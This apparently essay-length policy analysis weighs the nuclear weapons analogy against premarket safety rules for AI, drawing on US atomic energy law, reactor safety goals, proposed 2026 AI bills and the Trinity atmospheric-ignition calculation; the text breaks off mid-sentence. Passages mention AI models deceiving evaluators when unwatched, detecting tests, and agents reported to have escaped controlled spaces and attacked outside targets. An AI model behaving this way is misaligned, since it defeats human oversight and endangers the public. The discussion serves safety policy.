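# Limits of the nuclear weapons analogy for AI premarket safety requirements

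## What is being compared, and the three ways nuclear technology is governed

The nuclear weapons analogy compares advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to the atomic bomb. People who disagree about how governments should control AI all use it, and they draw different policies from it. In debates over safety rules, the usual argument is that AI could become as dangerous as the bomb, so the companies that build it should have to prove it safe before they release it. Critics usually reply that no government licenses private bombs, even with excellent evidence that a warhead is safe. They argue that the analogy, if it holds, supports government ownership or an effort to keep the technology in as few hands as possible, and that it should be dropped if it doesn't hold.

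The analogy became common after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Klyman and Piliero (2024) recall in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that within months leading researchers had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. The IAEA checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American power plants, and neither has authority over American nuclear weapons.

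It is easy to conflate different kinds of nuclear control. Reich (2026), a former US labor secretary writing on Substack, observed that corporations are not allowed to develop new nuclear weapons, then immediately said that potentially dangerous products should be regulated and their makers held accountable. A ban on private nuclear weapons goes much further than product regulation, and the reply about private bombs is persuasive because of that difference.

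### What a premarket requirement asks

A premarket safety requirement obliges a developer to convince a regulator that a system is safe before releasing it. Medicines are the familiar case. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called in October 2026 for an AI approval system modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, as Shibu (2026) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed an *AI Threat Prevention Act* in December 2026, pointing out that no US federal law requires even a risk evaluation before an AI system is released. Its bill would require independent testing and ban the most dangerous systems.

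Proposals differ on when the developer has to make its case. *Taking control* (2023) proposed prohibiting development above a certain threshold of compute (the computing power supplied by specialised chips) unless the developer first produced evidence of safety. That rule would apply before training, well before there is a product to market. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) covers both development and release. The principle in its title requires the developer to show that its activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. Lack of evidence therefore counts against the developer, and tests that find nothing alarming do not meet the standard if they could have missed the danger. The usual way to show that the standard is met is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

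Critics of strict premarket safety requirements call them a de facto moratorium because nobody can currently meet them. They argue that a burden of proof makes sense where engineers already know that some designs are safe and others are not, and the regulator wants each maker to show which kind it has built. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the critics say that nobody knows what a proof of safety would contain. A regulator who enforced the rule literally would therefore block every frontier model, while one who enforced it loosely might not block any of the dangerous ones. Developers would file thousands of pages that only a large firm's compliance department could produce, or they would prove something narrow, such as that a model never outputs a given slur, which has little bearing on the risk of catastrophe.

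Supporters answer that a default of "no" is different from a ban, because any developer with good enough evidence may go ahead. This is legally correct, but in practice the rule works as a ban for as long as no evidence is good enough, and some supporters concede this. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a single project to build AI of roughly human ability, favours strict adherence to affirmative safety but grants that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible before training. How close the rule comes to a moratorium depends on the standard developers must meet. "Proven safe" is a far harder test than "risk below a stated limit", but people on both sides use the phrases interchangeably.

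A declared ban is easier to recognise than a de facto moratorium. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. No evidence of safety from a developer would lift a permanent ban, whereas a de facto moratorium would lift, at least in principle, once the science advanced enough for somebody to make the safety case.

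### Bombs, materials and reactors

"The nuclear analogy" runs together three regimes, which put different demands on different people.

Nuclear weapons are under state control. The government owns them, or decides who builds them and what happens to them, and private firms work on them only as contractors. No company applies for approval, so there is no standard of evidence for granting it.

Nonproliferation policy governs nuclear materials and know-how. It limits how many actors hold a dangerous technology, mainly by restricting what they need to make it. For nuclear weapons, that is above all fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every such weapon requires. States restrict exports, bind one another by treaty (chiefly the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968), and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check that civilian material has not gone to weapons. The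 authorities want to know where the material is and who has it, so an enrichment plant that has never had an accident can still concern them, depending on which country has it.

Only the rules for civil reactors look like a premarket requirement. A private operator may build and run a reactor if it can persuade a regulator, with evidence, that the plant will be safe enough.

The United States separated bombs from power stations in two steps. Congress first kept the two together in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which made a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of all plants able to make fissile material in quantities that mattered for weapons, and of the material itself. Section 6 allowed the Commission to produce bombs, with the President's express consent at least once a year, and forbade anyone else to make, transfer or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's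 authority. Section 7 provided for licences for civil uses, but outside research and the Commission's own plants, no licence could cover an activity that produced fissile material as a by-product. A uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so in practice this ruled out private power stations. *Nuclear Power*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes the core of both military and civil nuclear technology under this act as a government monopoly.

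Congress conceded in section 1 that nobody could yet determine how civil atomic energy would affect society, and that the law would need revision. The Commission could not license any new industrial use until a report on that use and its likely social, political and economic effects had been before Congress for ninety days.

Congress revised the act eight years later. *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia entry, connects the change with the Soviet test of a thermonuclear device in August 1953 and the loss of the American monopoly, although the Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949. In December 1953, President Eisenhower offered in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the offer was partly an attempt to draw public attention away from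 the military uses of nuclear technology.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* then defined weapons and reactors separately. An "atomic weapon" is a device whose principal purpose is use as a weapon, or the development or testing of one. A "utilization facility", the category that includes reactors, is any equipment "except an atomic weapon" that uses significant quantities of fissile material. Sections 91 and 92 kept the old arrangement for weapons almost unchanged, including the President's yearly consent and the prohibition on everyone else. Sections 101 to 103 opened reactors to private business. Once the Commission had found that a type of facility had practical value, it could issue commercial licences for up to forty years to applicants whose work served a useful purpose and who were equipped to observe its safety standards.

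Section 182 put the burden on the applicant. A company that wanted to run a reactor had to supply the specifications and other information the Commission needed to find that the plant would "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress required adequate protection rather than proof that nothing could go wrong, and regulators later expressed this standard as numerical limits on reactor risk.

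The 1954 act also addressed nonproliferation. At the time, the United States owned the fuel inside private reactors, and operators had only the right to use it. Exporting a reactor required an agreement for cooperation with the receiving country. A single commission therefore administered all three regimes under one statute. *The McMahon Act*, an appendix from the National Academies Press, traces the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current rules to the 1954 act and its later amendments, and describes the 1946 act as a law about securing materials.

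The reply about private bombs is accurate but incomplete. Nobody has ever been able to apply under section 182 to sell a warhead, but the same act required companies to show that their reactors were safe before running them. Anyone who wants a nuclear precedent for premarket rules can point to that requirement.

Some advocates invoke nuclear power without invoking the bomb. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He also cited aviation, another industry with many layers of safeguards, according to the Hürriyet Daily News article *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. The objection about private bombs does not apply to this argument. Others mix the regimes. *A Safety and Security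 Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper, proposes to treat AI as America treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. The weapons comparison conveys the danger, but most of the proposed mechanisms come from civil regulation. The recommended hazard scale follows the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities, and the plan to place examiners inside AI companies follows the oversight of big banks and nuclear power plants.

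Klyman and Piliero think that AI could not be divided as Congress divided nuclear technology. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so a country can give up those two processes and keep its electricity. They see no similar boundary in an AI system, because a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Röhrlich objects that the nuclear boundary was not clear-cut either. On this account, most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line lay, and the line that exists came out of political, legal and technical bargaining. That is a fair correction, and it makes the lack of a ready-made line for AI weaker evidence than it seems that none could be drawn. Still, the nuclear negotiators had particular physical processes to bargain over, and it is hard to name the equivalent in a language model.

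### Harm by use and harm by malfunction

The regimes differ partly because the dangers differ. A bomb causes harm when someone uses it and it works as intended, whereas a reactor causes harm when it malfunctions. (A reactor can also supply a weapons programme with plutonium, which safeguards exist to detect.) Safety evidence suits reactors because the public fears a departure from the design, and the operator can show how unlikely such a departure is. The same evidence is nearly irrelevant for a bomb, because a more reliable warhead is more dangerous to the people it is aimed at.

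AI could do harm in both ways. Misuse is like the bomb, in that someone asks a model for help with a cyberattack or a pathogen and the model competently provides it. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse, is closer to a reactor malfunction. The system may perform superbly by any engineering measure, but it malfunctions in the sense that it departs from what its operators intended. Recent proposals cover both dangers. The Future of Life Institute lists help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons alongside the evasion of human control, and the hazard levels in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would likewise extend to loss of control. Robinson's warning is more about loss of control. Hürriyet Daily News reports that it rested on incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents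 escaped their controlled spaces and attacked outside targets.

A premarket requirement therefore has to address both loss of control and misuse, and the nuclear precedent helps only with loss of control. For that risk, the developer would submit evidence about the system, much as a reactor operator does. For misuse, the regulator would also need to know who can access the model, what they could do with it, and whether its safeguards hold against a determined user. Reactor licensing does not depend on the intentions of the people who buy the electricity. The comparison with private bombs is strongest for misuse, but it is imperfect because a chemistry model, unlike a bomb, has many harmless customers.

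### What researchers take from the nuclear case

Scholars have drawn on all three regimes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear experience to draw lessons for AI. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, the preprint server arXiv and the wider web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that did not engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements or law to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons.

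The 43 works fall into four problem areas. The first is the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible and argued over secrecy, and diplomats proposed international ownership of the dangerous parts. The second is security and strategy among rival states, including arms races and deterrence. The third is international institutions and agreements, for which the IAEA is the most common model. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where works draw lessons on risk limits, oversight bodies, liability and incident reporting from the regulation of nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. Wasil and colleagues belong to this fourth group. The other three groups mostly cover weapons history, Cold War strategy, treaties and the control of materials. So researchers who want developers to show that their systems are safe have already looked mostly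 to nuclear power, not nuclear weapons.

Hatz also defends the analogy against the common complaint that AI and nuclear technology are too different, arguing that several of its uses don't require close similarity. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts such as mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side attacks because both would perish. One proposal in the review adapts this into a standoff in which rivals deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Nuclear history also supplies warnings, and here the differences are useful because finding out why IAEA-style inspection would struggle with software teaches us about AI. Finally, the radical plans of the 1940s, which were serious enough to reach heads of government, make it easier to discuss equally radical plans now.

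A search for works that draw lessons from the nuclear case will mostly find authors who think there are lessons to draw, so the review is better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of how good the analogy is. Hatz distinguishes the looser uses that the review defends from the direct transfer of a policy, which does require close similarity. A rule modelled on reactor licensing, under which developers must satisfy a regulator before release, is a direct transfer. It requires frontier AI to resemble a reactor in the respects that make licensing work, including having a developer able to produce evidence of safety and a regulator able to judge it.

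## The case that nuclear-scale stakes call for proof of safety before release

Advocates of premarket safety requirements seldom write their argument out in steps, but their papers contain one of roughly this form:

1. A failure of advanced AI could be irreversible and could harm everyone, including people who never used the system.
2. The developer holds most of the evidence about the system and takes the profit from releasing it.
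3. Approving a dangerous system by mistake would cost far more than refusing a safe one by mistake.
4. So the developer should have to prove that its system is safe, and the regulator should refuse permission until it does.

In this argument, nuclear war is a measure of harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The paper adds that humanity may get only one attempt at controlling a very capable system, whereas people can correct course on climate change. If that is right, regulators cannot learn from accidents as they did in aviation, where investigators study each crash and manufacturers fix what caused it.

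Advocates want the developer to produce the evidence and someone else to judge it. The developer trained the model, ran the tests and can look inside it, while outsiders see only what the company shows them. But the developer also gains from approval while other people bear most of the risk, so it has a motive to interpret ambiguous results in its own favor. *Taking control* makes this complaint about responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise safeguards that depend on how dangerous their models turn out to be. Under such a policy, work continues until an auditor shows that a model already has dangerous capabilities, so the burden of proof falls on the auditor. A company may also set its commitments aside if it decides that a competitor is behaving recklessly.

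The argument's central claim is that wrongly approving an AI system can do more harm than wrongly refusing one. If a regulator refuses a safe system, the public loses its benefits for a while, but the developer can come back with better evidence. If the regulator approves a dangerous system, it may not get a chance to correct the mistake. People accept many false alarms from a smoke detector for the same reason. This difference in harm justifies demanding strong evidence, but not necessarily from the developer, since a well-funded regulator could do its own testing. Placing the burden on the developer also requires the claim about who holds the evidence.

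Critics deny that the harms are so unequal. According to Druzin and colleagues, the legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain while experts have reached no consensus on its danger, and he would postpone regulating that danger until regulators know more. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein objects more generally that a strong precautionary rule threatens to paralyse, because it also forbids the risks of inaction. Blocking a model, for example, might delay a medicine. But for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, Sunstein favours a large margin of safety, reached by the least costly means.

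Druzin and colleagues rightly count this exception as support for regulating AI. It gives weaker support to a rule that would stop every frontier release, since other measures could provide a margin of safety while giving up fewer benefits. How far to go depends on the chance of disaster and the benefits lost by refusing a release, a break-even calculation whose inputs are in dispute.

### What the developer would have to show

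*Affirmative safety* suggests a separate numerical limit for each category of risk. The limit is 1 in 100,000 for each of widespread loss of control, AI-enabled biological weapons, and cyberattacks that threaten national security. It is 1 in 10,000 for large-scale discrimination or misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. These figures are illustrative, and the paper leaves the actual limits to regulators.

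Even as illustrations, these limits are incomplete. They could apply to each model, each year or a company's whole existence, and the choice matters. If regulators approved a thousand models, each exactly at the 1 in 100,000 limit for loss of control, the combined chance of at least one disaster would be about 1%. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing eight billion people also amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. Even a limit this low may therefore be lenient for harm on this scale.

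The proposed limit would still be far below some insiders' estimates of the present danger. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25%. The lower figure is ten thousand times the limit. Amodei was referring to AI as a whole, not to a single model, but no plausible way of dividing the risk among models would close the gap.

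Evidence that a model is safe could come from its behaviour, its internal workings or the way the developer built it. To gather behavioural evidence, the most familiar kind, testers give the model many varied inputs, including hostile ones, and check what it does. A test called sandwiching checks whether training on imperfect human feedback teaches a model to please people instead of being correct. A novice helps train the model on a task the novice only partly understands, and an expert then checks the results. The training method has failed if the model has learned to give answers that satisfy the novice but are not correct.

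Testing a model's behaviour cannot rule out that it acts well only while it thinks someone is watching. *Affirmative safety* therefore proposes a test of the developer's tools for reading a model's internals. Examiners would prepare perhaps a hundred models, some of them trained to disregard instructions when the overseer seems inattentive. All of the models would behave identically on the chosen inputs, and the developer would have to identify the deceptive ones from their internals. The test is attractive because the examiners know the right answer and the developer does not. But it assumes that deception planted on purpose resembles deception that arises by accident.

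The ideal evidence about how a system is built would be a mathematical proof that it stays within certain bounds. The paper also treats facts about the company as evidence. A developer might have to show that the model would be hard to steal, that staff can raise safety concerns and get a response, and that somebody could shut the system down in an emergency. The paper draws directly on nuclear practice here, describing how IAEA teams visit plants, interview staff and review how managers make decisions.

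It is unclear how much of this a developer could supply. The paper acknowledged in 2024 that the leading approach to reading models' internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that formal guarantees for frontier models were rare. Testing is also limited, because being 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, under conditions like those of real use. Models that can detect when they are being tested undermine that last condition, since they may behave differently in real use. A developer who took the illustrative limit literally would therefore need a theory of why the model is safe, which nobody has yet.

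### The reactor numbers

*Affirmative safety* takes its nuclear figures from power stations. It reports that reactor designs must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years, and that plants must keep the risk of death from accidents below 0.1%. According to a footnote, the 0.1% is a fraction of other risks rather than a probability, which makes the standard much stricter than it may first appear.

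The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out its safety goals in a 1986 policy statement. For a person living near a plant, the added risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The added risk of fatal cancer for people in the area should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal allows a plant to add about 5 in 10 million a year. The commission later adopted 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year as a supporting benchmark for core damage. If each of the roughly 95 American reactors had exactly that risk, one core would be damaged about every hundred years on average. A damaged core would not necessarily kill anyone outside the plant, because a containment building stands between it and the public.

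These are policy goals, and an applicant does not earn a licence by meeting them. The legal test is "adequate protection", a standard that Congress wrote into the 1954 act and that has no official numerical value. Applicants satisfy it mainly by complying with detailed engineering rules. Those with new designs also submit a calculation of accident risk, which the commission's staff compare with the goals. *Affirmative safety* therefore overstates the precedent by saying that plants "must" meet the numerical goals. A law that refused a licence to any AI developer who missed a numerical limit would be stricter in form than the reactor licensing it was modelled on.

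In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations within eighteen months and to decide on licences faster. Anyone who recommends American reactor licensing as a model now has to specify which version of the rules they mean.

The timing of the nuclear safety goals also supports the critics. The commission adopted them almost thirty years after the first American commercial plant began operating, and seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. By then engineers had long records of how often pumps, valves and pipes failed. AI regulators would set numerical limits at the start, when they know least about how the technology fails.

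### A judge's dissent on weapons tests

Weapons programmes have mostly checked their own work. For example, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The nearest legal precedent for outsiders demanding proof of safety is a dissenting opinion from 1995.

In June of that year, France announced a final series of eight nuclear tests at the Pacific atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa. New Zealand went to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. It asked the judges to declare the tests unlawful, or at least unlawful until an environmental assessment had established that they would not contaminate the sea.

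New Zealand could no longer bring a new case, because France had withdrawn from the treaty that gave the court jurisdiction. It relied instead on a 1974 judgment about earlier French tests, which allowed it to return if the "basis" of that judgment changed. The International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995), a summary of the outcome, records that the judges dismissed the request by twelve votes to three. They did so without considering whether the new tests were safe, because they held that the 1974 judgment rested on France's promise to stop testing in the atmosphere and the new tests were underground.

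In a dissent published by the International Court of Justice (1995), Judge Christopher Weeramantry described two ways of dealing with proof. The ordinary way required New Zealand to show a plausible case of danger. The other, from environmental law, placed the burden on whoever threatened the damage, so the court would presume the danger unless France proved the tests safe. Weeramantry thought this second approach was well enough established for the court to use, but he applied the ordinary one and found that New Zealand had met it.

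His reason for taking the reversal seriously was that France had the information. According to New Zealand, France had allowed only three limited investigations at Mururoa and none at Fangataufa, where the larger explosions had taken place. One of those missions, led by the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, concluded that radioactive material could leak within 100 to 300 years. France replied that its opponents imagined "disasters of Hollywoodian proportions". Weeramantry observed that if France was right, an assessment confirming it would have defeated New Zealand's claim. This is the best argument for reversing the burden in general: a party that has good evidence loses little by having to produce it. (France carried out six of the eight tests and stopped in January 1996.)

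Druzin and colleagues apply the dissent to AI. They argue that developers should carry the burden of proof because they ought to understand the threat their products pose before marketing them, and that states should refuse authorisation until the possible adverse effects, including the existential threat, are "fully understood". They find similar wording in the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, and in a 1992 treaty. Under that treaty, if France and Britain wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea, they had to report studies showing that no hazard would result.

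They concede that a reversed burden of proof does not yet have enough international support to count as law. The court declined to adopt one in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. It held that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting the relevant treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. A state could impose such a burden on its own developers by statute, but the dissent does not establish that international law already requires it to.

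The analogy also has a factual weakness. France knew, or could easily have found out, the condition of its test atolls. An AI developer may be nearly as ignorant as everyone else about whether its next model will stay under control, so ordering it to disclose what it knows will not prove the model safe. "Fully understood" is also an extreme standard. Doctors prescribe some medicines without anyone fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown their effects on patients.

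### Stakes from the bomb, remedy from the reactor

Weeramantry's dissent is the nearest weapons precedent, but the danger at issue was an accidental leak. New Zealand wanted to know whether the rock would contain the radioactive material from France's tests, and nobody asked France to prove that its warheads would be harmless in war.

This helps answer critics of the nuclear analogy, who can fairly object that advocates take their stakes from weapons and their remedy from reactors. If the comparison with bombs is what makes AI frightening, critics can ask why the policy for bombs does not follow. Their description of the advocates is accurate. *Affirmative safety* opens with the statement that ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, then takes its method from reactor safety, electrical engineering and standards for infant cribs. *Taking control* quotes the same statement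 and cites nuclear safety as its example of a sector where developers carry the burden of proof.

Advocates can reply that any technology that might malfunction calls for proof of safety before release. A crib maker has to show that its crib will not collapse, even though a collapse would do far less harm than a nuclear explosion. Evidence of safety is useful whenever the maker does not want the feared outcome and can make it less likely, and the size of the harm determines how demanding the evidence must be. On this view, advocates can consistently compare the harm to nuclear war and borrow the procedure from reactor licensing.

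I think the reply succeeds for loss of control, though it leaves the nuclear comparison with very little to do.

If proof of safety is appropriate for both cribs and reactors, an advocate could argue for it without mentioning nuclear weapons. The reply also does not address misuse.

The objection is stronger when applied to the numbers. The illustrative limit for loss of control is ten times stricter than the benchmark for core damage, but the harm could be vastly greater. A UN-backed study in 2005 estimated that Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident so far, could eventually kill up to about 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. The world's population is two million times that number. A society that believed one reactor could kill everyone might well refuse to license any private reactors, even if operators provided good safety documentation.

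*Taking control* partly accepts this. It proposes two compute thresholds. Companies working between them would have to show evidence of safety, as reactor operators do. Above the higher threshold, 10^24 computing operations, only a single international institution could build systems. Today's frontier models are well past that point, so they would fall under something closer to the regime for bombs, and the reactor-style rule would cover only the less dangerous systems.

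### The American bills of late 2026

Lawmakers have been less explicit about their nuclear precedents, but they face the same choice about the burden of proof. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The choice between requiring prior approval and relying on a power to block matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. A prior approval rule would then keep the model unreleased, while a power to block would let the developer go ahead unless the government found grounds to stop it.

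Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the argument for proof before release, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Schiff had given his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), citing developers losing control of AI agents and Congress's earlier failure to regulate social media. However, requiring prior approval does not by itself settle how much evidence is enough.

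Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July 2026.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, because a system could escape human control before it became a product. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues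 judge the proposal the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take eighteen months to start.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version from July relied on disclosure. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes a duty to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or at its release. The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also from her office, defined a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That is the scale of an industrial accident, far below a nuclear war, so legislators evidently did not need nuclear-scale stakes to justify intervening.

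Other drafts leave the burden with the government. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

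## What nuclear weapons programmes had to show before a test

The United States never had to prove to an outside regulator that a nuclear test would be safe. Before the first test, in July 1945, its scientists investigated whether a single explosion could ignite the atmosphere. This is the closest example in the history of nuclear weapons to proof of safety before release. From 1968 the government also set a limit on the chance that a weapon in storage or transit would go off by accident. In both cases, the people who built or owned the bombs decided whether the evidence was good enough.

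### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to figure out how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that the explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy at extreme temperatures. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. The hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar worry.

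Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Compton later wrote that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, a remark that Ord (2022) quotes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. In a 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton wrote that the two men had agreed that nobody should make a bomb unless the calculations showed firmly that it could not explode the air or the sea. In principle, this put the burden of proof on the people building the bomb. However, Compton and Oppenheimer were setting the condition for their own project, and work continued while they waited for the answer.

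The first answer came quickly from Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. He examined Teller's idea and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". According to a 1991 interview with Bethe, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he returned from Michigan.

The fullest surviving version of the argument is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. It dates from August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, unpublished report in 1943, so LA-602 may differ from the version the project's leaders had before Trinity.

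Nitrogen fusion throws out fast fragments, which collide with the nuclei around them and heat the air. Some of that heat passes to electrons, which emit X-rays that escape because air is largely transparent to them. Burning can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. The physicists therefore had to show that the ratio of the loss rate to the gain rate, L(T)/G(T), which they called the safety factor, stays above 1 at every temperature T.

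G(T) was hard to estimate because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The calculation therefore exaggerated the danger wherever there was uncertainty. In its most pessimistic version, nuclei reacted whenever they came close enough to touch, even at energies where electrical repulsion would nearly always keep them apart. The calculation also assumed that every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic plausible one.

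Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor was about 1.6 at its lowest, which the authors found uncomfortably small given the uncertainties, as the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein explains in a comment accompanying Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023). But it fell that low only at around a hundred billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air heated by a bomb at a few million degrees.

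The report gave two more reasons for reassurance. A bomb would have to heat a large volume of air, because fusion energy would leak out of a small one, and no weapon then under consideration could do that. And if a fireball began to grow, it would lose energy faster as it grew, because light crossing it would pick up energy from the hot electrons before escaping.

The paper's ending is less confident. It says that expecting the nitrogen reaction to spread would be unreasonable, but allows a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way than the one modelled. It also warns that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

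In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the analysis from first principles, and Breit's group reached essentially the same conclusion. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that nobody told them directly why the numbers mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measurements showed fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. The theory was right, but the measurements that a strict regulator would have wanted before Trinity came years after it.

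It is unclear how worried the scientists were by 1945. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets at Trinity on whether the atmosphere would ignite. The flash lasted so much longer than expected that to James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, it briefly seemed that the atmosphere had ignited. Soon after the war Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition was "extremely unlikely", as Time reported, and by the 1970s he was calling it impossible. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown tired of the question and was playing down the earlier concern.

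Even so, the calculation deserved a good deal of trust. It dealt with one named mechanism, and physicists understood the forces involved well. It also didn't depend on knowing the true reaction rate, because it used the highest rate that seemed physically possible and showed that even then the fire would not spread.

### Compton's "three in a million"

In March 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. That threshold is the best-known number in this story, but it does not appear in LA-602.

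Almost everything about this is in dispute, including the number. The physicist Adrian Kent and the science writer Philip Ball both give it as three in a million. Horgan's two accounts give it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find no estimate of risk in LA-602, nor any result from which to derive one. Kent asked Bethe about this through a colleague in 2000. Bethe thought Compton had invented the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Ball, writing in Nautilus, doubts how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word. Kent infers that it did take place, because Compton lived for three more years and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with human survival.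 Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still frightened by the idea years later, which would explain how Compton could sincerely give a number that no calculation had produced.

The number may record what Compton felt in 1959, but there is no good evidence that the project applied a numerical threshold in 1945. It would also have been hard to apply one. An argument like LA-602 says that the chance of ignition is zero if the argument is sound, so the remaining risk comes from the possibility that it isn't:

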